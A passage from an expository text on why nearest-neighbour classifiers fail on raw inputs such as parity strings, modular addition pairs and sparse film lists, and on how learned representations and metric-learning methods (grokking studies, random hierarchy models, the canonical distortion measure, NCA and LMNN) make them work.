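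Bengio and colleagues derived a similar result for labels that alternate along a straight line. If the line crosses the boundary between the two labels m times, a Gaussian-kernel classifier needs at least m/2 Gaussians to reproduce the boundary. 1-NN needs at least m + 1 examples, because the points closest to any one example form a convex region, which covers at most one unbroken stretch of the line. Both minimums grow in proportion to the number of crossings, even if the labels follow a regular pattern. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bound applies only when the classifier must reproduce the boundary exactly. If a boundary is wavy but most of the data lie far from it, a straight line may be accurate enough, and two Gaussians can produce one.

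A label that changes often can still have a short description. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio and colleagues point out that a short program can define parity or a sine wave, however many times the output changes. A learner that preferred short programs would need few examples of either. They used this thought experiment to show that learning such functions does not require detailed knowledge of the task.

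They also found that d + 1 Gaussians are enough for parity if the centres need not be strings of bits. The centres lie at equal intervals along the diagonal from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1), with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. A string with i ones projects onto centre i, counting from zero. Its distance from the diagonal scales the values of all the Gaussians by the same factor, so the sign of f depends only on the number of 1s.

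This solution in effect represents each string by its count of 1s. 1-NN on the count needs very little data, whereas a million labels were not enough on the raw bits. With 100 labelled strings of 50 bits, about 97 per cent of new strings have the same count as a labelled one, and 1-NN on the count gets all of these right.

Relying on nearby examples is not a fault in itself. Zakai and Ritov's *How Local Should a Learning Method Be?* proves that any method that reaches the lowest possible error on all distributions must be local in a weak sense: with enough data, replacing the labels of distant examples hardly changes its predictions. k-NN is local in a stricter sense, since it almost always ignores distant labels. The paper also shows that, for any method with this stricter property, another method does better on one family of one-dimensional problems.

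### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each input is a pair (a, b) of whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, and its label is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 61, the label of (60, 5) is 4. The task has p possible labels instead of two, and k-NN outputs the most common one among the neighbours.

Researchers usually code each operand as an indicator vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the position of the number, and join the two lists to form the input. Two different pairs are at distance √2 if they share one operand and 2 if they share neither. The nearest neighbours of a query (a, b) are therefore pairs that share one operand with it, such as (a, b′), and their sums always differ from the right one. With p = 61 and half of the 3,721 pairs labelled, about 60 labelled pairs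 share one operand with the query. 1-NN scores 0 per cent, as does k-NN for any k up to about 40, whereas random guessing would score 1.6 per cent.

Each sum occurs once in every row and column of the addition table, so any sum found among the labelled pairs in the query's row and column can be ruled out. A vote among these neighbours instead picks the most common of the wrong sums. Coding the operands as plain numbers hardly helps, because (a + 1, b), which has a different sum, is then among the closest pairs to (a, b). With this coding and half of the pairs labelled, 1-NN would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

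A better representation of the pair (a, b) is a single angle. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) describes a construction that places a at 360a/p degrees on a circle, does the same for b, and adds the two angles. All pairs with the same sum modulo p then have the same angle. With p = 61 and 300 labelled pairs, about 99 per cent of new pairs have the same sum as a labelled one, so 1-NN on the final angle would label them correctly. Placing a and b on circles without adding the angles would not be enough, because (a + 1, b) would still be very close to (a, b) despite having a different sum.

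### Systems that learn modular addition

Mallinar and colleagues tested whether a kernel machine could solve the task by learning its own measure of similarity. Like the Gaussian-kernel classifier above, a kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum over training examples. Here, a matrix M determines how much each combination of input entries counts towards similarity. M starts as the identity matrix, so similarity is first measured on the raw input. The method then alternates between fitting the training pairs exactly and adjusting M to give more weight to the input directions that most affect the predictions.

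With p = 61 and a kernel based on squared inner products, test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100 per cent. The machine fitted the training pairs perfectly in every round, so only the change in M can explain the improvement. Subtraction, multiplication and division gave the same result. For addition with p = 97, the machine had to be trained on about a quarter of all pairs for test accuracy to rise sharply.

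The learned matrices had a striped pattern. In the blocks that link the first operand to the second, each row repeated the row above, shifted by one place and wrapping around at the end. Mallinar and colleagues filled such blocks with random numbers that followed the same pattern of shifts, and used them to transform the inputs of an ordinary Gaussian-kernel machine. This machine did better than the one that had to learn M. Building the wrap-around structure into the inputs was evidently enough, although the kernel machine still had to learn the sums.

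Even with the learned matrix, 1-NN might fail. A kernel machine adds up positive and negative contributions from all the training examples, whereas 1-NN uses only the closest one. Also, with a matrix of the form Mallinar and colleagues describe, the pairs that share exactly one operand with the query remain equally far from it.

Neural networks also learn the task. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on half of the pairs for p = 61. The networks fitted the training pairs while test accuracy was still 0 per cent, and test accuracy then reached 100 per cent within 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks' weights developed the same striped pattern. When a network gives the right answer for every pair, pairs with the same sum have similar outputs, so 1-NN works well with the distance between outputs.

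In a second experiment, the networks trained on only 17.5 per cent of the pairs. Networks given inputs transformed by a random striped matrix reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while those given the plain indicator vectors had not reached it after 3,000.

Researchers call this late jump in test accuracy grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which uses addition with p = 31, counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95 per cent at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the pairs for p = 113 took around 10,000 epochs to reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the rest. The late jump did not occur without regularisation, which discourages large weights.

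The transformer's test accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a transformer trained on 15 per cent of the pairs for p = 97 had a test accuracy near zero after 25,000 epochs. With 30 per cent, it fitted the training pairs after about 200 steps and reached 100 per cent accuracy on the remaining pairs after 9,100 steps. With 75 per cent or more, test accuracy rose almost as fast as training accuracy. 1-NN on the indicator vectors would score zero in all these cases.

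The task can be learned without the delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found that the delay shrinks smoothly as the initial weights get smaller. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used 20 per cent of the pairs for training at p = 97, notes that the delay disappears with larger training sets.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain why a fixed similarity measure does badly here. With indicator vectors, any two different numbers are equally far apart, so the input does not encode their order. For a kernel method that treats all numbers alike, every scrambled version of the addition table is exactly as hard to learn as the real one. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that such a method, if its kernel is chosen without using the data, needs a constant fraction of all p² pairs to get a low squared error, while suitably regularised two-layer networks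 need only about p^(5/3) pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For p near 1,000, that is 100,000 out of a million. The comparison is incomplete, because a large squared error does not imply many wrong answers, and they left open whether the kernel result also holds for classification error. The kernel result does not cover the learned matrix of Mallinar and colleagues, which depends on the data, or their random striped matrix, which does not treat all numbers alike.

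The two groups disagree about what happens during the delay. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, networks first behave like a fixed kernel and start to learn useful features only after they have fitted the training data. Mallinar and colleagues found that their kernel machine's features improved gradually from the start, long before test accuracy rose, and they saw little sign of two stages in their networks.

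Later work supports the idea that algorithmic structure starts to form early in training. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks in which each hidden unit responds to the operands in a wave-like pattern. The positions of these waves still mostly added up correctly in networks that could not generalise because many of their training labels were wrong. Idealised models built from those positions reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, while the networks themselves reached 0.40 per cent. Idealised models built partway through training, before the networks had generalised at all, also reached substantial accuracy. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how two-layer networks learn such wave-like features.

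It is less clear why training leads to the right table. Mallinar and colleagues note that the missing entries of an addition table could be filled in many ways, and they know of no simple principle, such as smoothness, that picks out the correct one.

### Parity is also hard for networks

Networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, also do poorly on the parity of all the bits in a long string, and on parity over any large unknown set of bits. The failure of 1-NN on parity therefore does not by itself show that a learned representation would succeed.

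If the labels contain no errors, each labelled string gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which bits count. Around 60 random strings of 50 bits are almost always enough to solve for all of them by elimination. Gradient descent has difficulty even with enough data because partly correct guesses match the labels no better than wrong ones. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* notes that different parity functions are uncorrelated when all strings are equally likely, which means that any two of them agree on exactly half the strings. If 25 bits count, a guess that includes 24 of them still matches the labels on only half the strings. The averages that guide gradient descent therefore give almost no information about which bits to use.

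Parity over a few bits is easier to learn. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 relevant bits out of 50, and more than 10^14 ways to choose 25. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained various networks on strings of n bits of which only k count. On small problems, the networks learned the task abruptly after about n^O(k) steps, where the exponent grows in proportion to k. This is close to the known lower limit for methods that learn only from averages over the data. The paper's analysis shows that the networks do not find the relevant bits by chance. The gradient gradually strengthens the weights on those bits, even though the error does not fall until late in training, much as in modular addition.

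Mori and Ueda (2022), in *Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions*, studied a version with continuous inputs. The label was the sign of the product of two or three fixed inputs, which depends on whether an even or odd number of them are negative. Each example had 500 inputs for the product of two and 100 for the product of three, with 10,000 and 20,000 training examples respectively. Deeper networks made fewer errors in both cases. Depth also reduced the error when they trained networks to predict the product of two inputs rather than its sign. With the neural tangent kernel, a fixed similarity measure that describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, the error instead increased with depth.

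Finding the relevant bits greatly reduces the data that k-NN needs. Suppose three of 50 bits are relevant and we have 10,000 labelled strings. On the raw bits, 1-NN is right about 56 per cent of the time, and even the best k gives less than 65 per cent. With a million strings, k-NN with k near 1,000 would be right about 99 per cent of the time. If the distance uses only the three relevant bits, 1-NN needs just 40 labelled strings to match that accuracy.

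## Generative models in which inputs with the same meaning share little

Parity and modular addition have labels that change with every small change to the input, but few everyday tasks do. A more common difficulty is that many inputs with the same meaning have almost nothing in common, as with "the dog bit the man" and its paraphrase. Researchers study this with generative models, which are explicit procedures for producing data. Each procedure starts from a hidden description, such as a person's taste in films, and turns it into an input with some randomness. When the label depends only on the hidden description, researchers can calculate how often similar inputs have the same label.

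### Recovering a hidden variable

Arora and Risteski write each input as x = g(h, r), where h is the hidden variable, r is random and g is a fixed function. An encoder f tries to work back from x to h. They call it (γ, β)-valid if, with probability at least β,

‖f(x) − h‖ ≤ (1 − γ)‖h‖.

Both γ and β are close to 1 for a good encoder. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.99, for example, the estimate differs from h by at most 5 per cent of the length of h for 99 inputs in 100.

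Suppose the label probability is a function C(h) of the hidden variable h, and C is Lipschitz with constant c. Then C(f(x)) differs from C(h) by at most c‖f(x) − h‖, which is at most c(1 − γ)‖h‖ with probability β or more. With c = 2, γ = 0.95 and ‖h‖ = 1, the difference is at most 0.1. Arora and Risteski call this proposition "trivial", but it means the labels no longer have to change slowly with any distance on x for k-NN to work. k-NN on f(x) needs only enough labelled examples to cover the values of h, which may be far fewer than the possible inputs.

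Some generative models have no valid encoder. If two very different values of h could both easily have produced x, no function of x can be close to both. Arora and Risteski prove that if an encoder f is valid, then for most inputs x, nearly all the plausible values of h lie near f(x).

### Users who share a genre but few titles

Their main example is a film service that has only a short list of films each user has liked. There are G genres with m films each. A fraction p of each genre's films are common to all G genres, and the rest belong to that genre alone. Each user likes one genre and lists T different films picked at random from it. The task is to predict whether a user will like some other film, which they will if it belongs to their genre. On the raw lists, a user's nearest neighbours are the users whose lists share the most films with theirs.

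The argument against k-NN has four steps:

1. Each title on one user's list has a chance of T/m of appearing on the list of another user with the same genre. The two therefore share T²/m titles on average. As in the birthday paradox, T must be near √m before they can expect to share even one.
2. If T is well below √m, the chance that they share τ titles is at most (T²/m)^τ, which falls quickly as τ grows.
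3. Users with different genres can share only common films. This reduces the chance of sharing τ titles by a factor of about p^τ.
4. Before we look at the lists, the odds that two users like different genres are G − 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds for two users who share τ titles are about (G − 1)p^τ to 1.

Arora and Risteski state the result for T below m^(1/2−ε), where ε is a positive constant. For any constant a, with high probability, no two of m^a users share more than 3a/ε titles. If two users share any number of titles up to that limit, the odds that they like different genres are at least of order G. The factor p^τ counts as a constant here because τ is bounded, but it matters when G is a particular number.

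The figures below show how much this matters when m = 10,000, T = 20, p = 0.3 and G = 100. They are calculated from the model and are not results that Arora and Risteski report.

| Titles shared | Odds that the users like different genres | Other users needed to expect one such match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 to 1 | about 80 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | about 14,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 to 1 | about 3.5 million |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1 | about 1 billion |

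A match becomes more likely than not to like the same genre only when it shares four titles with the user. A new user would need about a billion others to expect one such match, and about 1.8 billion to expect one who also likes the same genre. The theorem's limit on shared titles is loose for 10,000 users. It allows up to 17, but direct calculation gives only about a 5 per cent chance that any pair shares four.

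An encoder that is given the films in each genre needs far fewer titles. A single title from outside the common films identifies the genre, so the encoder fails only if every title on the new user's list is common. Arora and Risteski's formula, ln(m)/(1 − p), gives about 13 titles, and the chance of failure is then about one in six million. With four titles it would still be under 1 per cent.

### Two ways to rescue the neighbours

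The simplest fix is to ignore the common films. Two users who share any other title must like the same genre, so 1-NN is right whenever it finds a match. On average, a new user has one such match among about 3,600 others, and the chance of at least one among 10,000 is about 93 per cent. The raw lists therefore contain enough information for k-NN, and this small change to the distance makes it usable.

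That change requires knowing which films are common, which has to be learned from data. This is easy here, even without labels, because among 10,000 lists a common film appears about 20 times, while any other film appears 0.2 times on average. Text search uses a similar correction when it gives frequent words less weight. Counting how often each film appears works because uninformative films are frequent in this model. If every film belonged to the same number of genres, all films would be about equally frequent, and an encoder would have to learn from which films appear together.

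k-NN can also be accurate with a large vote if the task is to name the user's genre. Suppose the service has 100,000 other users. About 1,200 of them share at least one title with a new user. Roughly 39 of these like the new user's genre, and about 12 like each of the other 99 genres. Most of the votes are therefore wrong, but they are spread over so many genres that a vote among all 1,200 users picks the right one about 98 per cent of the time. 1-NN would be right only about 15 per cent of the time.

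Majority voting does not help with the yes-or-no question in Arora and Risteski's example. If a film belongs to a single genre, only about 39 of the 1,200 neighbours of a user who likes that genre will like the film, so the majority answer is no. Answering no for everyone would be right for 99 per cent of users, but it would identify none of the users who like the film. How much raw distance harms classification thus depends on the label and the voting rule as well as on the lists.

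### The neighbour graph and longer lists

Manifold learning uses neighbours more cleverly than k-NN does. It assumes that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, and it often starts by linking each input to its nearest neighbours and then analyses the whole graph. Arora and Risteski prove a limit on all methods that start from such a graph in the film model. Their graph links users who share at least a fixed number of titles. If the number of genres grows while the average number of links per user stays bounded, no statistical test can reliably tell this graph from one in which every pair of users is equally likely to be linked, however much computing time the test uses.

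In the numerical example, linking users who share two titles gives each of 14,000 users about one link. Around one link in ten joins users with the same genre, compared with one in a hundred by chance. The theorem concerns sparse graphs like this one, so it does not contradict the success of a vote among 1,200 neighbours. It also covers only methods that use the graph without the titles, and the titles still identify the genres.

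Raw overlap becomes reliable when the lists are long. Arora and Risteski show this for T of at least order √m·log m, even if each user likes s genres, provided that any two genres have few films in common. Users with the same s genres then share about T²/(sm) titles, while users who differ in at least one genre share at most about (1/s − 1/s²)T²/m. With m = 10,000, T = 2,000 and s = 2, these values are about 200 and 100 titles, with typical deviations of ten or so. k-NN then works as long as someone else in the data likes the same pair of genres. Whether k-NN fails on the raw input therefore depends on both how much each input records and how many users there are.

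An encoder also reduces the number of labels needed. In another version of the model, the M films are divided at random among the genres, and the label depends on which genres a user likes. Once an encoder has been learned from unlabelled lists, the number of labelled users a classifier needs depends on the genres and hardly at all on M. With only a few labelled users and no unlabelled lists, no method can do much better than guessing, because a new user's titles will mostly be ones it has never seen. With a million films and 100 labelled users who list 20 titles each, a new user's list includes a title from the labelled lists at most about 4 per cent of the time, which limits accuracy to about 52 per cent. This limit applies to neural networks as much as to k-NN. The encoder's advantage comes from the unlabelled data, which k-NN on raw lists does not use.

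Arora and Risteski also study a model in which the hidden variable is a direction h, representing the user's taste, instead of a set of genres. Each film has a vector W, and the user picks a film with probability proportional to exp(W · h). Adding up the vectors of the listed films and scaling the sum to length 1 gives a valid encoder once the list has on the order of log M titles. The proof assumes that the film vectors point in random directions and that the encoder is given them. Gradient descent finds such vectors in practice, but Arora and Risteski give no guarantee that it will.

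### Meanings built up in levels

One layer of hidden genres is a crude picture of language or images, where words form phrases and edges form shapes. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which builds inputs through L levels of rules. The process starts from one of n_c classes and replaces it with a group of s symbols, then replaces each of those with s lower-level symbols. After L rounds, the input is a string of s^L letters. At each replacement, the process picks at random from m interchangeable groups, called synonyms. The rules are also random, except that two different parents can never produce the same group.

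Here is a small instance with two levels, groups of two and two versions of everything:

| Symbol | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | P P | P Q |
| Class 2 | Q P | Q Q |
| P | a b | c a |
| Q | a a | c b |

Class 1 can become P P, which can then become "abab" or "caca". These two strings differ in all four positions, although they come from the same hidden symbols. The string "aaab" comes from Q P and belongs to class 2, but it differs from "abab" in only one position. If the stored examples are "caca" and "aaab", 1-NN wrongly assigns "abab" to class 2.

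The same thing happens in larger instances. With L = 3, s = 2 and ten classes, and with ten symbols per level and ten versions of each, all 10^8 strings of eight letters are possible. Changing one letter in a string preserves the class only about 25 per cent of the time, averaged over random rules. With 10,000 training examples, the closest one usually differs from a new string in two or three letters, and 1-NN is right about 13 per cent of the time by calculation, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

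### Why deep networks need fewer examples

Cagnetta and colleagues trained neural networks of various depths on this model. Convolutional networks apply the same weights to every group of neighbouring letters. Those with L + 1 layers needed about n_c·m^L examples to bring their error below a tenth of the error from guessing. In the instance with 10^8 possible strings, the formula gives 10,000 examples. Deep networks without the convolutional structure also learned the task, but needed about s^L times as many examples. Both counts grow only as a power of the input length, s^L.

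Two-layer networks needed to train on a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, a number that grows exponentially with the input length. Deep networks whose weights barely moved during training also had error well above zero, even when the training set contained nearly every possible input. So depth alone was not enough, and the network also had to change its representation during training.

The formula n_c·m^L comes from comparing a signal with sampling noise:

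1. Two versions of the same symbol occur equally often in every class, since nothing else in the string depends on which version was picked. Versions of different symbols usually have different class frequencies, so a learner can find the synonyms by counting.
2. For a given class, m^L sequences of choices lead to the group of letters at a given position, and there are mv possible groups, where v is the number of symbols per level. Each group therefore arises from about m^L/(mv) sequences. Because the rules are random, this number varies between classes by a relative amount of about √(mv/m^L).
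3. Among n training examples, each combination of class and group appears about n/(n_c·mv) times. The relative sampling noise is about √(n_c·mv/n).
4. The noise falls to the size of the signal when n = n_c·m^L.

Once a network treats the versions of each lowest-level symbol as identical, the string effectively becomes s times shorter, and the same process can repeat at the next level. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by swapping groups of letters for their synonyms and measuring how much the network's internal representation changed, relative to the difference between the representations of two unrelated strings. The change dropped to near zero at about the same number of examples as the networks needed to learn to classify.

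k-NN would do well on such a representation. If it records only the highest-level group of symbols, the instance with 10^8 strings has just 100 different representations. With 500 labelled examples, over 99 per cent of new strings would have the same representation as a labelled one.

Networks learn the task from correlations between small parts of the string and the class. Cagnetta and colleagues also built a variant in which every group of symbols is equally common in every class. With two classes, two symbols and two ways to write each symbol, this variant reduces to parity. Deep convolutional networks failed to learn it, often doing little better than guessing even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. These networks can therefore learn a hierarchy of hidden symbols only if small parts of the input correlate with the class.

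### Proofs and extensions

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from about m^L examples, ignoring smaller factors. Their network has L layers, is given the grouping of the letters in advance, and is trained one layer at a time. Each layer learns to predict the class from a single group of symbols, and its outputs are nearly equal for synonyms. The proof assumes that groups with different parents have noticeably different class probabilities, which holds with high probability for suitably random rules. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still supported only by experiments and heuristic arguments.

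An algorithm can find most of the hierarchy without labels. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, use the fact that synonyms also have the same neighbours. For each group of letters, their algorithm records which symbols tend to appear in a nearby group, clusters the groups with similar records and replaces each group with the name of its cluster. It then repeats this on the shorter string. They prove that about v·m³ unlabelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to recover every hidden level below the class, whatever the depth.

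By comparison, methods that learn by predicting missing letters need about v·m^(L+1) examples. With v = 16 and m = 4, that is about 16,000 for four levels and four million for eight, whereas the formula that grows as m³ gives about 1,000 for both. Korchinski and colleagues also found the m³ growth in experiments with data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict its own internal representations. On the order of v·m labelled examples are then enough to attach the classes.

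The result holds only if the rules leave a fixed share of letter groups unused. In the instance where all 10^8 strings are possible, they are also equally likely, so the hierarchy cannot be inferred from unlabelled examples. Other ways of learning a distance, such as contrastive learning from pairs that should match, also depend on some regularity in the data.

A feature in an image can move slightly without changing what the picture shows, but even a small shift can produce a large pixel distance, as with the white line shifted by one pixel. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds such shifts to the model by surrounding each informative symbol with s₀ blanks, at every level, and letting the symbol take any of the s₀ + 1 positions. Convolutional networks then needed about (s₀ + 1)² times as many examples as they did without the blanks. Networks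 that had to learn separate weights for each position needed about (s₀ + 1)^L times as many, where L is the number of levels. For s₀ = 1 and five levels, these factors are 4 and 32. The networks became insensitive to shifts and to synonyms at about the same amount of training data.

A learned representation can also perform worse than a fixed one. Petrini's *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that shallow fully connected networks learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the data, but can do badly when rotations or smooth deformations of the input leave the label unchanged. On such tasks, a kernel method with a fixed similarity measure may do better. The architecture has to suit the kind of variation that does not affect the label.

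### How far the models resemble real data

The film model assumes that every film in a genre is equally popular and that lists contain no mistakes. Real users concentrate on well-known titles, so their lists overlap more than the model predicts, but those titles are the least informative about taste. The model also assumes that genre alone determines what a user likes. If tastes varied within a genre, identifying the genre would not be enough to fully predict the label.

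The random hierarchy model simplifies even more. Every input has a tree of the same shape, every group of letters has exactly one parent, and all versions of a symbol are equally common. Real sentences vary in length and structure, and a word such as "bank" has several meanings that only context can distinguish. Korchinski and colleagues list variable trees, rules that can apply to their own output, and rules that depend on context as future extensions. Only tests on real sentences can show how much these omissions matter for k-NN.

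Some evidence suggests that the hierarchical picture applies to real data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues took three levels and between 5 and 15 versions per symbol as reasonable values. The formula then gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which they found comparable to what modern networks need. This is a weak test, since they chose the values by judgement and the range is wide. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) offers a more specific test, applying the same kind of hierarchy to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The theory predicts an abrupt change during this process, and experiments on images and text confirmed it.

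## How a distance is learned from data

### The distance that the labels define

For every task, the difference in label probability, |η(x) − η(x′)|, is a distance that suits k-NN. It is a pseudometric because different inputs with the same label probability are at distance zero. Under this distance, the label probability is Lipschitz with c = 1 by definition. The distance also reduces each input to one number between 0 and 1, so a modest number of examples gives most queries a close neighbour. In the parity task, strings with the same label are at distance 0 and strings with opposite labels are at distance 1, so 1-NN makes no mistakes once it has one example of each label.

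Using this distance requires solving the task first. Computing it for a new input x requires η(x), and anyone who knows η(x) can already classify x by answering 1 when η(x) is at least one half. The distance also does not remove label noise.

Learning a distance from labels leads back to the same quantity. Zhou, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Generalization analysis with deep ReLU networks for metric and similarity learning*, consider functions of two inputs that should be negative when the labels match and positive when they differ. For the hinge loss, a common penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, they prove that the best possible function is

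sgn(1 − 2⟨P_x, P_x′⟩),

where P_x lists the probability of each label at x, and ⟨P_x, P_x′⟩ is the probability that the labels of x and x′ agree. They conclude that training an embedding with this loss amounts to learning the label probabilities. They call this function the "true metric", but it is not a metric in the usual sense. If x has three equally likely labels, two labels drawn independently at x agree only one time in three, so the function rates x as different from itself.

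A learned distance saves work only if some of the knowledge behind it comes from a source other than the new task's labels, such as related tasks or pairs of inputs known to be similar.

### Similarity for a family of tasks

"Similarity for the task" has a precise meaning when one distance has to serve many tasks. Baxter (2019), in *The Canonical Distortion Measure for Vector Quantization and Function Approximation*, work first presented in 1997, starts from an environment, which is a set of functions on the inputs and a probability distribution over them. Each function f is one task. The canonical distortion measure is the average difference between the outputs for two inputs:

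ρ(x, x′) = average over f of σ(f(x), f(x′)),

where σ measures how far apart two outputs are. If the outputs are labels of 0 or 1 and σ is the squared difference, ρ(x, x′) is the probability that a randomly chosen task gives x and x′ different labels.

Suppose three tasks are equally likely: whether a dog bit a person, whether a person bit a dog, and whether the sentence is an animal story. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get different labels in two of the three tasks, so ρ = 2/3. "The dog bit the man" and "a hound sank its teeth into some fellow" get the same label in all three, so ρ = 0. If the environment contains only the animal-story task, the distance between any two of these sentences is zero.

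Baxter and Bartlett, in *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification*, prove that this distance, ρ, is the best one for 1-NN when error is averaged over tasks. If 1-NN copies the label of a stored example x′ to a query x, the chance of a mistake, averaged over tasks, equals ρ(x, x′). Choosing the stored example with the smallest ρ therefore gives the lowest average error for every query and every set of stored inputs. Another distance may still do better on an individual task. The proof also assumes noise-free labels and covers only k = 1.

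Baxter calculated the measure for some simple environments:

- If the tasks are linear functions with coefficients drawn evenly from a cube centred on zero, ρ is proportional to squared Euclidean distance. The converse also holds, so Euclidean distance is the canonical measure only for linear tasks. Recognising a face is not a linear function of pixel values, so this argument gives no support to pixel distance.
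- If the tasks are linear classifiers with no preferred direction, ρ = θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Cosine similarity ranks inputs in the same order as this angle.
- If the tasks are the functions ax² on the interval from −1 to 1, ρ is proportional to |x − y||x + y|. The inputs x and −x are then at distance zero, because no task in the environment tells them apart.

In practice, the measure ρ has to be estimated from a sample of tasks. If every task is a weighted sum of the same features, ρ is a squared Euclidean distance between feature vectors after a linear change of coordinates. A network that learns these features from some tasks therefore provides a distance for the others. Baxter and Bartlett tested this on 90,918 images of 3,018 printed Kanji characters. They trained a network to recognise 400 of the characters and used its last hidden layer as the features. With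 all other characters grouped into one extra class, 1-NN on these features had an error of 2.2 per cent, against 2.85 per cent for the network's own classifiers. When 1-NN had to distinguish all 3,018 characters, its error was 7.5 per cent, although the network had never learned to tell 2,618 of them apart. A nearest-neighbour system with hand-designed features had reached an error of 4.8 per cent on the same data.

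Voting over more neighbours raised the error in the first test, to 2.54 per cent with k = 3 and 3.99 per cent with k = 20. Baxter and Bartlett warn that a close approximation to ρ does not always give 1-NN a low error. They show that it does when few inputs are positive examples of more than one task, as with characters.

Baxter concedes that learning the distance measure is "overkill" for someone with only a few tasks, who would do better to learn each one directly. Learning the measure is worthwhile when many tasks share the same structure.

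### Reweighting and mixing features

With labels for a single task, the simplest way to learn a distance is to apply a matrix A to every input and then use Euclidean distance:

d_A(x, x′) = ‖Ax − Ax′‖².

This is usually called a Mahalanobis distance. *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Weinberger and Saul, 2009) describes it as a linear transformation of the whole input space before ordinary k-NN. A diagonal A gives each feature its own weight, which would correct the melon grower's choice of units. Other matrices also mix features. For parity, a matrix with a single row of ones turns each string into its count of 1s, and 1-NN works well on that count.

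The natural goal is to choose A so that 1-NN classifies each training example correctly from the others. That score is hard to optimise because it stays constant as A changes, then jumps when some example acquires a new nearest neighbour. Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, replace it with a smooth version in which example i picks its neighbour at random, with nearer examples more likely:

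p_ij = exp(−‖Ax_i − Ax_j‖²) / Σ_(l≠i) exp(−‖Ax_i − Ax_l‖²).

The probability that i picks an example with its own label is p_i, the sum of p_ij over those examples. The method adjusts A by gradient ascent to increase the sum of all the p_i.

A small example shows how this removes noise. Four training inputs each have a signal feature and a noise feature. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 2) have label 0, and (1, 0) and (1, 2) have label 1. On the raw features, the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0), at distance 1, while the other input with label 0 is at distance 2. Each of the other three inputs is also nearest to one with a different label, so 1-NN misclassifies all four. If we multiply the signal by s and the noise by t, the squared distance from each input to the one with the same label is 4t², and the squared distances to the other two are s² and s² + 4t².

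| Signal weight s | Noise weight t | Correct by 1-NN | Probability p_i of picking the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 of 4 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0.96 |

The 1-NN score jumps from 0 to 4 as t passes 0.5, but p_i rises steadily, which gives gradient ascent a direction to follow. The last row shows that multiplying A by a constant greater than 1 leaves the order of the distances unchanged but makes the random choice favour the nearest examples more. Goldberger and colleagues note that learning the scale of A in effect also means learning how many neighbours to use.

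Their method can have several local optima. Large margin nearest neighbour, which Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul (2005), in *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*, introduced, avoids this problem. It chooses a few neighbours j with the same label for each example i, and minimises

Σ d_A(x_i, x_j) + β Σ max(0, 1 + d_A(x_i, x_j) − d_A(x_i, x_l)),

where l runs over the examples with a different label and β balances the two sums. The first sum pulls the chosen neighbours closer. The second penalises any differently labelled example that is not at least 1 farther away than they are. In the four-point example, the nearest wrong example adds a penalty of 1 + 4 − 1 = 4 on the raw features, while the weights s = 1 and t = 0 bring both sums to zero. The objective is convex in the matrix AᵀA, so every local optimum is a global one.

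Goldberger and colleagues compared their method with Euclidean distance and other linear methods on six data sets, and it consistently performed as well or better on held-out examples. The method also reduces the number of dimensions if the matrix A has fewer rows than columns. In one test, a matrix with two rows separated photographs of 18 people using two numbers per picture instead of 560 pixels.

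Linear maps cannot handle synonyms in general, as the small hierarchy from the previous section shows. There, "ab" and "ca" are versions of P, while "aa" and "cb" are versions of Q. If each letter at each position has its own indicator feature, the vectors for "ab" and "ca" have the same sum as those for "aa" and "cb", because both pairs contain the same letters in the same positions. A linear map keeps these sums equal, so if it sends both versions of P to a single point and both versions of Q to a single point, those two points must be the same. Merging the synonyms while keeping P and Q apart therefore requires a nonlinear encoder.

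### Learning from a predictor's gradients

Another way to find useful features is to fit a predictor f and see which changes to the input affect its output. The average gradient outer product collects this information in a matrix:

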